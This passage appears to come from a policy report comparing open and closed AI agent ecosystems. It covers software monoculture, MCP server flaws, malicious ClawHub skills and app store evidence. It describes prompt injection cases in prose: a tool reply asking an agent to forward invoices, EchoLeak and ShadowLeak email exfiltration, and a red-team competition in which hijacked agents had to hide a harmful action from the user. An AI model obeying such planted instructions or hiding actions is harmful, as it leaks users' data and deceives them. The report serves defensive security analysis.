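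Bugs can also be related, so finding one can lead to others. For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors whose obscure design attracted little outside attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, other people quickly found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. Secrecy had kept the number of known flaws low, but the processors were still weak.

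A large number of rare bugs favours attackers whether or not the code is public. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each appearing on average once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find and fix about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 0.1%.

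Other departures help open projects. Programmers may take more care if they know strangers will read their work, which lowers *K*. Secrecy can also weaken accountability when several companies supply a product's parts. A smartcard may combine a chip, an operating system and security software from different firms, and Anderson thought obscure designs made it easier for them to blame one another.

### Comparisons of open and closed software

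Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, examined the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used packages, eight open source and nine closed. He matched programs that did the same job, such as the Firefox and Internet Explorer browsers, and checked which flaws were still unpatched in February 2009.

| Median across packages | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of published flaws, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
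| Share of flaws rated highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share of flaws without a patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |

The open programs did better on all three measures, but neither difference in severity was statistically significant. Schryen concluded that a supplier's policy mattered more than whether its code was public. Microsoft, for instance, had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched but 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. The open programs varied less, from 5% for the Thunderbird email program to 26% for the Apache web server.

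With only 17 packages, a statistical test can easily miss a real difference, and the result for highly severe flaws came close to significance (p = 0.06). Schryen's study is therefore good evidence against a large, consistent advantage for closed code, but weaker evidence that open and closed code are equally secure. The study also covers only published flaws, and companies may fix others without disclosing them.

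In a 2010 paper quoted by LinuxInsider, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College measured attacks and reported that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open source software, started sooner and made more attempts. His findings are compatible with Schryen's. Two programs can have equally serious flaws, but attackers who can read the code and the patch that repairs it may need less time to write an attack. Users who install updates late then suffer more.

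Public code also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. Schryen cites research on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, which found that flaws present at the start of the study had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the web, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

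### When AI finds the flaws

AI can now do much of the review that public code used to lack. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, including several major encryption libraries. The flaws in the libraries were programming errors, unlike the mathematical weakness in HAWK.

Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, giving selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was less sure how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding them.

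In Anderson's model, making bugs in public code easier to find need not favour attackers or defenders, because maintainers, volunteers and customers can run the same kind of AI as the attackers. But the model also assumes that bugs are repaired immediately, and AI may make that assumption less realistic. Anthropic says that language models already find so many bugs that the people who check and repair them struggle to keep up. Checking was also slow in its work on AES, where the AI needed about a week to find the improved attack and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

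A project with two unpaid maintainers may be worse off than a company with a large security team, even if both receive the same vulnerability reports. This is a reason to fund maintainers and automate testing, but a weak reason to hide the code, because the project would also lose the fixes that outsiders would have sent.

Closed programs that run on a customer's device lose more of their protection. Companies usually distribute these programs in compiled form, as processor instructions that are hard for people to read. Specialists can reconstruct much of what the instructions do, as Midnight Blue did with the TETRA radio, but the work has been slow and expensive. If AI makes it cheap, an attacker who has only the compiled program could learn nearly as much as one who has stolen the source code.

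In the numerical example, the attacker's expected time would then fall from 10,000 hours to 2,000. If the company's testers gained the same ability, they would need another 8,000 hours of work at the new speed to bring it back to 10,000. A company can avoid much of this by searching its own source code with AI first, which is easier than searching the compiled program, but customers can't check whether it has done so.

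Secrecy still gives some protection to software that stays on a company's own servers, because an attacker never receives a copy to analyse. Many agents run partly on such servers. An attacker can't disassemble a hosted agent's model or filters, but can still send the agent text and watch what it does, which may be enough for a prompt injection.

### Where the comparison with encryption stops

Cryptographers can usually agree on whether someone has broken a cipher. For signatures, a participant in NIST's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024) quotes the requirement that they be "existentially unforgeable" under an "adaptive chosen message attack". In such an attack, the attacker may ask for valid signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures, and wins by producing a valid signature on even one new message. Anthropic could therefore demonstrate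 the HAWK-256 attack by using a recovered key to sign a message and checking the signature with the standard software.

Agent security has no equivalent definition. Suppose an agent emails a bank statement to an address it found on a web page. If it was following hidden instructions on the page, its security has failed. If the user asked it to send the statement to her accountant and the page was the accountant's website, it has acted correctly. The tool call and permissions could be identical in both cases, so a tester also has to know what the user wanted.

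Anderson's model requires testers to use a consistent definition of a bug, but people testing agents may not share one. One tester may count every harmful action by an agent, and another only those that an attacker caused. The second would ignore an agent that misunderstood its user and deleted too many emails. Repairs are also less certain than in ordinary code, because a model trained to resist one malicious instruction may still be vulnerable to many rewordings of it. Prompt injection may therefore resemble Anderson's system with a million rare bugs, in which defenders make little progress by fixing one at a time.

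Some parts of an agent allow precise tests. An engineer can define exactly when a payment service should reject an expired token, or when a wallet should block a transfer above the owner's limit. Experience with encryption applies best to these parts, and it favours publishing the design and the reasons for it, then paying people to attack it before anyone depends on it. The owner of a closed platform could publish and test its permission system this way and still decide which tools may connect.

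## Whether one common platform or standard puts everyone at risk

Even careful testing leaves flaws in a design, and the harm they do depends partly on how many people use it. Consensys warned NIST that rules that only large platforms could meet would produce a monoculture, in which one flaw affects every user. Security researchers borrowed the term from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of identical ones.

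### The 2003 report on Microsoft

The best-known case against software monocultures is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to essential services. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. CCIA, the trade association that later commented on NIST's agent guidance, published the report.

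The paper's main concern was "cascade failure", in which each infected computer attacks others. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, had spread quickly because the software on its targets was predictable. Backup computers with the same flaw don't protect against such an attack.

Geer and colleagues also blamed lock-in. They argued that Microsoft kept the interfaces between its programs complex and undocumented so that rivals couldn't replace any one part. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones. Assuming that the number of flaws increases with the square of a program's size, they concluded that Microsoft's products should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This estimate relies on a rule of thumb, not a count of flaws, and the rest of their argument doesn't depend on it.

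They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces, offer Office on other operating systems and develop future interfaces jointly with other companies. Like Consensys, they saw interoperability as a remedy for monoculture.

Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft. eWeek reported that both companies denied Microsoft had played any part in it. CCIA had an interest too, since its members included Microsoft's competitor Sun, as Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003) pointed out.

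### The arithmetic of shared flaws

Suppose ten platforms have equal numbers of users, and each has a 10% chance every year of a serious flaw that hits all its users. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are hit in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and the chance that at least one is hit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten run the same code, they share any flaw in it, so each year there is a 10% chance that every user is hit and a 90% chance that none are.

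The last column of the table shows a mixed case. Each platform still has a total risk of 10%, but part of that risk comes from a component that all ten share, which has a 1% chance of a serious flaw each year.

| | Same code everywhere | Independent flaws | Mostly independent, one shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of users hit in a year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one platform is hit | 10% | 65% | 62% |
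| Chance that at least half of users are hit | 10% | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Chance that everyone is hit | 10% | One in ten billion | 1% |

The average user is no safer with ten platforms than with one. Having more platforms makes widespread failures much rarer but small ones more frequent. This is worthwhile when the harm grows faster than the number of people affected. If one bank's payment agents stop working, its customers can use another bank's card, but if every bank's agents stop, shops may be unable to sell food. Having more platforms helps little with stolen holiday photographs, because ten small thefts are about as bad as one large one.

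Even a small shared component removes most of this protection. In the mixed case, the chance that everyone is hit is a hundred million times higher than with fully independent flaws. A government that wants to avoid a monoculture therefore has to check whether products share components, as well as count suppliers.

The calculation also assumes that a platform's popularity doesn't affect its risk. Attackers prefer common targets, and a worm spreads faster if most of the machines it reaches are vulnerable. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, called this extra risk the "monoculture penalty" on his blog, Freedom to Tinker (2004). But the owner of a popular platform can afford more security staff.

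### Objections to diversity

In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. Airlines, for example, standardise their fleets because it makes the planes cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, even though a design fault could then ground the whole fleet.

Bradner (2004) called the monoculture argument "accurate but irrelevant" because he doubted that anyone could find more than three suppliers of desktop operating systems. But if each platform had a 10% chance of being hit, even three independent platforms would cut the chance of everyone being hit from 10% to 0.1%.

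In a 2004 debate with Geer, Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, questioned whether different systems would fail independently, arguing that if two systems split the market, attackers would learn to attack both. He also pointed out that the Slammer worm had caused great disruption after reaching less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. If an attack on a few machines can bring down a network that everyone uses, the chance that at least one platform is hit matters most, and diversity raises that chance. Felten, who described the debate in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, agreed with Geer about the danger of monoculture and with Charney that its critics had no compelling remedy.

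Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 report's seven authors, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which is partly why no worm infects them all. He also thought one system locked down by experts was safer than two set up by less skilled staff. An organisation that runs several systems is also exposed to the flaws in each.

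Schneier's last objection applies to diversity within one organisation. If a hospital runs all ten platforms from the example, and a break-in on any of them exposes its patient records, its yearly risk of exposure is 65%. If ten hospitals each choose a different platform, each faces a 10% risk, and all ten are very unlikely to be breached in the same year.

In 2007, the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers and asked outside experts for advice. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported their findings. The experts believed that the most common attacks exploited mistakes in how people set up their machines. They found that a single, carefully prepared configuration would prevent many of these attacks but would make attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging.

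They advised the Air Force to go ahead and add artificial diversity. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at different points in memory on different machines. An attack written for one arrangement would usually crash a machine with a different arrangement instead of taking control of it. When Microsoft announced this kind of feature in 2006, Geer claimed "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

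NIST could follow similar reasoning for agents. A standard configuration would help a small clinic with no security staff, provided NIST doesn't also push every clinic towards the same code.

### CrowdStrike

The security company CrowdStrike sells closed software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Early on 19 July 2024, it sent its Windows customers a faulty file of detection settings. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the file through, and Windows crashed when the software loaded it, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

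Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionately large because many companies that run critical services used CrowdStrike. Market share alone would not have revealed this monoculture.

The outage supports part of the 2003 argument. Mac and Linux computers kept working, so a company that used several operating systems could have kept some of its services running. But releasing the faulty update in stages would have been a cheaper remedy than buying different computers. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent detection settings to everyone at once to keep up with new attacks. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and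 waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release these files in stages. The owner of a closed agent platform would face the same choice between speed and caution when releasing a new prompt injection filter.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the open-source library OpenSSL, shows that an open standard can have the same problem. OpenSSL implements TLS, the open standard that encrypts web connections. An optional TLS feature checks that a connection still works by having one computer send a short message for the other to echo. The request includes the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check against the actual message. An attacker could send a very short message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys.

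In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited sites. The internet research company Netcraft found the affected feature switched on at 17.5% of the encrypted sites in its survey. By either figure, one coding error exposed a large part of the web.

The TLS standard required software to reject such requests, so the standard itself was not at fault. Microsoft's web server was unaffected, and several other open-source libraries handled the requests safely. Websites that used them were protected even though they followed the same standard. Some closed products were vulnerable because they contained OpenSSL, including IBM's web server and the one Google wrote for its own sites. Competing products can therefore be much less diverse than they seem, because they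 may share the same code.

Nobody could repair every copy of OpenSSL centrally. The 500 most popular sites had all installed the fix for Heartbleed within 48 hours, but 11% of encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable after two days, and 3% almost two months later. Three weeks after the flaw became public, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, which increased patching among them by 47%. The maintainers of a shared agent protocol would similarly need a way to find and warn people running old versions.

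### One standard, many programs

The Air Force's advisers warned that "standards constitute a monoculture", whereas the 2003 report recommended more standards to prevent one. Both had a point. A standard is a specification that different programs, or implementations, follow, so a mistake in the specification can affect all of them, while a coding error affects only the implementation that contains it.

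| Arrangement | Specifications | Implementations | What one flaw can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant closed platform | One | One | Nearly everyone |
| Three rival closed platforms | Three | Three | One platform's users, unless the platforms share components |
| An open standard with one popular implementation | One | One in practice | Nearly everyone |
| An open standard with several independent implementations | One | Several | One implementation's users if it is a coding error, everyone if it is in the specification |

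An open standard allows many implementations, but writing and testing a second one costs money, and most developers would rather use code that already works. A successful standard also reduces the number of specifications, since its purpose is to get everyone to use the same one. The "diversity of interoperable" implementations that Consensys argues for therefore depends on somebody paying to build and maintain them.

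MCP has some of this diversity. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications with code on GitHub and found that 81.1% used an official software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library that handles the protocol. The developers of the rest wrote that part themselves. But official kits exist for at least seven programming languages, and a coding error in one need not appear in another, so MCP is less concentrated than it would be if those applications all shared one kit. However, the study counted applications, not users, and a flaw in one very popular product could matter more than hundreds of flaws in small ones.

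*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) confirmed 24 flaws that had become public by February 2026. Eleven were in servers, eight in client software and five in the kits. A flaw in one server usually affects only that server's users, but a flaw in a kit can spread to every application built with it. The paper traced three of the 24 to gaps in the specification, which had left developers to work out some protections themselves, so separate teams can make the same mistake without sharing any code. Twenty-four cases are too few to give reliable proportions, but they show that flaws occur in both the kits and the specification.

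If NIST recommends a protocol, it could therefore check that at least two teams have implemented it independently. It could also advise agencies to record which kit each of their agents uses, so they know which agents to update when somebody finds a flaw in a kit.

### Agents built on the same few models

Agents on rival platforms may still depend on the same AI model. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, has identified the small number of model suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). A single bank can't see how many others rely on the same model.

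If a provider's service goes down, an agent can switch to another model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, reports that most application developers keep a backup with a different provider. Open protocols make switching easier because the backup model can use the same tools. But a backup helps less if both models make the same mistakes.

Copies of one model make very similar mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents that used the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A standard formula gives this figure. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* agents are worth

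*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten agents and the measured correlation of 0.68, that is 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. With a million agents it would still be less than 1.5.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Overlapping training data is one likely reason.

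These figures depend on how the researchers define independence. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also match more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture "can virtually disappear" if an analyst changes the baseline or the set of models and questions. Two models that give the same wrong answer to a quiz question also won't necessarily obey the same malicious instruction.

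In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks that succeeded in a public competition also worked on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Using a different model can therefore stop many crude attacks, but the best ones often work on several models. The competition may somewhat overstate how often attacks carry over between models, because contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another.

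This matters to a company that uses a second model to check the first. Suppose each model misses one attack in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. But if an attack that gets past the first model also gets past the second 44–81% of the time, both will miss between one in 230 and one in 120 attacks.

A fixed limit outside the model, such as a wallet's weekly spending cap, adds more protection because the software that enforces it never reads the text that tricked the models.

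## Whether an open market for agent tools can be made safe

An open protocol lets anyone offer tools to agents, so small developers can reach the same customers as large companies, but criminals can too. Somebody has to filter out harmful tools, preferably without becoming the kind of gatekeeper that supporters of open standards want to avoid.

### Why a tool is a double risk

A tool from a stranger can harm an agent's owner in two ways. It is a program, so it may steal files or passwords if it runs on the owner's computer. It also returns text, which the model may treat as an instruction. Anthropic told NIST that traditional guidance on software supply chains does not cover the second danger.

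Suppose a shopkeeper's agent uses a currency converter that runs on another company's server. The converter has no access to the shopkeeper's files or email. But if it replies with an exchange rate followed by a request to forward recent invoices to a certain address, the agent may send them with its own email tool. Checking each tool's permissions separately would not prevent this theft.

A remote tool like this converter can also become malicious after a user approves it. When a user installs a tool on her own computer, she keeps one version, which she or a reviewer can inspect. The operator of a remote tool can change it at any time without changing its address. If the developer sells the tool or an intruder takes over the server, the program that runs may no longer be the one the user approved. An agent's application could save the tool's description and ask for approval again whenever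 the description changes, but it can't do the same for the tool's results, because they are supposed to vary.

Many agents also use skills, which are written instructions for a task such as filing expenses. A skill may contain no program code. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, points out that a malicious skill can therefore work entirely through ordinary language, which a scanner looking for harmful code may miss.

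### MCP's security record

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check who was connecting, because developers at first used it for programs on their own machines. In March 2025 the maintainers made OAuth the standard way to log in to a remote server, but server owners could still choose not to require a login. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

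The largest audit of these logins is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found 7,973 live servers through search engines for internet-connected machines, and 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. The danger is smaller than that figure suggests, because most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But on one of them, a company had mistakenly put an internal customer database online, exposing more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

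Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Many of the flaws could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. However, the 119 came from 2,428 servers with OAuth, and the team had to leave out 316 that were behind strict corporate access controls, so the sample probably excludes the best-protected servers.

A second audit, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested 414 public servers in July 2026 and reported that 91.8% had no OAuth, though a server without OAuth can still require a secret key. About 70% of the servers in the larger audit also lacked OAuth, so the two results are closer than they first appear. Padilla also found 68 flaws serious enough to report to the servers' owners. Of 464 servers that he confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were experiments.

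Some flaws are in tools that companies rely on. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of about 300 official MCP servers that found flaws in three widely used ones. The flaws included missing logins and database queries that the software did not check properly. These are old mistakes in web programming, and developers could make them just as easily in tools built on a private protocol.

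The security company OX Security blamed MCP's official software kits for a more general problem. When an application uses a kit to start an MCP server on its own machine, the kit runs whatever start command it receives, even if the command doesn't start a server. An outsider who can supply that command can take control of the machine. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX estimated that 200,000 servers were at risk. Anthropic replied that the kits were behaving as expected, since the user can refuse the change, and later added a warning to its security policy.

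Anthropic has a point, because software that starts other programs has to run commands. But OX found ten flaws in separate products during the same research, and a safer default in the shared kits would probably have taken less work than ten repairs. OX also tested how carefully marketplaces check new entries by submitting a harmless imitation of a malicious server to 11 of them, and nine accepted it, according to Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026).

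The maintainers do repair coding errors in the kits, but each developer still has to install the new version. In September 2026 they fixed an error in the Python kit that could let a malicious server steal login credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Abandoned servers are a harder problem. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install servers they remember from their training data, even after their developers have stopped maintaining them. A platform's owner could remove such servers from its list, but nobody can remove them from an open market as a whole.

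### OpenClaw's registry

Criminals have already attacked one open market, ClawHub, on a large scale. ClawHub is the public registry where users share skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in late January 2026. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) told NIST in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that agents of this kind were often insecure yet widely adopted. At that time, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill by uploading a single file.

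The attackers gave their skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the keys that give software access to paid AI services. Some deceived the user rather than the model, with a fake error message and a request to paste in a command. Koi Security disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Five weeks later, Anthropic wrote to NIST that its list of threats came from its own research and not from observed incidents, but one threat on the list, compromised skills, had already occurred.

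*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security firm Antiy linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. The malicious share of the registry is much less certain. *SkillGate* (2026) puts the 1,184 at roughly 20% of listed skills, which implies a registry of about 5,900. But Bitdefender, another security company, scanned more than 10,700 skills, which would make the share about 11%.

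Two later studies used software to search for malicious skills and then confirmed the results by hand. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) covered ClawHub. The table compares their results with the two early counts that *ASTELD* reports.

| Count | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security's first audit of ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
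| Bitdefender's scan of ClawHub | At least 824 | At least 10,700 | About 8% |
| Seven registries, including ClawHub | 400 | About 150,000 | 0.3% |
| ClawHub on 20 April 2026 | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% |

The later shares are lower partly because the registry had grown so much. They are also minimums, since the researchers read only the skills their software had flagged, which in the April study were 2,473 out of 66,157. The table therefore can't show how much safer ClawHub became between February and April.

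ClawHub did become better at removing malicious skills. By 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. ClawHub said in May, in a reply printed in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), that it reviewed skills automatically, scanned their files and blocked downloads of malicious releases. But *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to run security checks, including ClawHub. Removing a skill also doesn't recover anything it has already stolen. None of these studies counts the victims, and ClawHub's download figures are a poor substitute because the attackers inflated them.

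### Incidents in closed agents

Closed agents have exposed data without any malicious tool. In 2025 Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could send the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot read the email, the instructions could make it collect other data from the victim's organisation and send it out, without the victim clicking on anything. The title of a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls this the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system.

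Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while NIST's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden text could make the agent search a user's Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's website. The agent did this from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's security software might have had nothing to detect. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

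Copilot had leaked data before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 that let an attacker make Copilot hide data from a user's inbox in a link and ask the user to click on it. Microsoft didn't fix the flaw until July, so control over the whole product doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Reviewing tools wouldn't have prevented any of these three attacks, because the hostile text arrived by ordinary email.

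The 1,184 malicious skills are listings that criminals posted, while the three flaws are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated, so comparing the two counts doesn't show that closed agents are hundreds of times safer. One flaw in Copilot could expose far more people than a skill nobody downloads. Outsiders can also search a public registry for malicious skills, but they learn about many incidents on a closed platform only if its owner discloses them.

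To compare open and closed systems fairly, we would need to know what share of agents doing similar work in each lost data or money in a year. No such figures exist. Incident reports like those the Open Secure AI Alliance proposes could supply the number of agents affected, but companies would also have to publish how many agents they run.

### What the red-teaming study measured

The organisers of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed recorded every attempt, so the share that succeeded can be calculated. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and CAISI helped to design the analysis. Competing for a prize pool of $40,000, 464 people tried to hijack 13 models with indirect prompt injections. They worked in simulated settings where the agent used tools, wrote code or operated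 a computer screen.

An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply. For the attack to succeed in one scenario, an assistant looking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted and against Opus in 13 of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such tests can help users compare the risks of different models.

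These percentages don't measure the chance that a real attack will work. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a criminal usually wouldn't have. They could also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can easily send many messages.

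Some of the paper's authors worked for companies whose models were in the competition. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder for anyone to favour one. The models are about a year old, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger public challenge that tests complete agent products. Those results should be more useful to buyers, because a product's permissions and filters may stop an attack that would succeed against the model alone.

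The competition gives little support to either side of the argument over closed platforms. The models with published weights were generally easier to hijack, but the model hijacked at the highest rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is closed.

### Evidence from phone app stores

Phone app stores have faced a similar problem for longer. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) examined records from 12 million Android phones between June and September 2019. It counted apps as unwanted if they were malware or "potentially unwanted" programs, such as apps that show abusive advertising. Of the apps that people installed from Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app stores.

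Measured by installations, the other stores were about 2.4 times as risky as Google Play, rather than five times. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones, while the other stores accounted for 5.7% and 10.4%. Google Play was still the largest source of unwanted apps because so many people used it.

The app stores run by Amazon and the phone maker Vivo were almost as safe as Google Play, but users of some other popular stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. Companies other than the operating system's owner can therefore review apps well, but having more stores doesn't ensure that they will.

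Another study, *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021), found that Google was slower than other stores to remove harmful apps, which lasted an estimated 77 days on average on Google Play and 34 days elsewhere. The study inferred these periods from the dates when customers' phones installed each app. Apps in small stores have fewer recorded installations, so the method may underestimate how long they lasted, which could explain part of the difference.

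Both studies relied on customer data from NortonLifeLock, which sells security software for phones. Its researchers worked on the first with the IMDEA Software Institute, according to NDTV, and on the second with Boston University. The company benefits if people think their phones are at risk. In the second study, the researchers also criticise Android for preventing security products from removing malicious apps themselves, a rule that Norton would like Google to change. The finding that Google Play had the best defences is more persuasive, because it doesn't help Norton sell anything.

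Apple can cite the first study as evidence that central review works, and its critics can cite Amazon's store. Neither study covers iPhones, and neither is a close match for agents, because a skill isn't confined like a phone app and can act with whatever permissions its agent has. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found wording about running system commands in 58% of the ClawHub skills they could read. Such commands may be harmless, but a reviewer has to check more than whether a skill contains known malware.

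### Curation and who does it

Anthropic proposes curation, in which a trusted party reviews tools before agents connect to them. It keeps a directory of reviewed connectors for its Claude models but lets users add others, which is a compromise between a closed store and an unfiltered market. It advises users to try an unreviewed tool first in a sandbox, an isolated environment without real data.

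Letting users bypass the directory reduces Anthropic's power over rivals, but it also weakens the protection the directory gives users. The permissions study that Apple cited suggests that many people would add unreviewed tools carelessly. An employer can forbid unreviewed tools on work accounts. For everyone else, an application could allow them but keep them out of any session in which the agent can read email or make payments.

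Anthropic itself reviews the directory, but it gave no criteria for admission when it described the directory to NIST. It did ask NIST to describe a reasonable vetting process for companies that run tool marketplaces. That would be a good use of NIST's guidance. A developer whose tool Anthropic rejects currently has no public standard to appeal to, and a customer cannot tell whether approval means that a person read the code or that a program found no known virus.

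Registries have begun to use several security scanners. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that ClawHub shows results from Nvidia's and Tencent's scanners as well as its own, and that another registry, skills.sh, also uses three. But the scanners differ widely in how often they raise warnings. Nvidia's raised at least a low-risk warning for 91.4% of ClawHub's skills, and Tencent's did so for 55.2%. Nvidia's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of all ClawHub skills. Most users would probably learn to ignore advice that ruled out almost half the market.

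Xiong and Zhang examined an earlier set of three scanners on ClawHub. At least one of them flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, but only 446 were flagged by all three. To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The most sensitive scanner, which used a language model, caught 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, while the least sensitive caught 22%.

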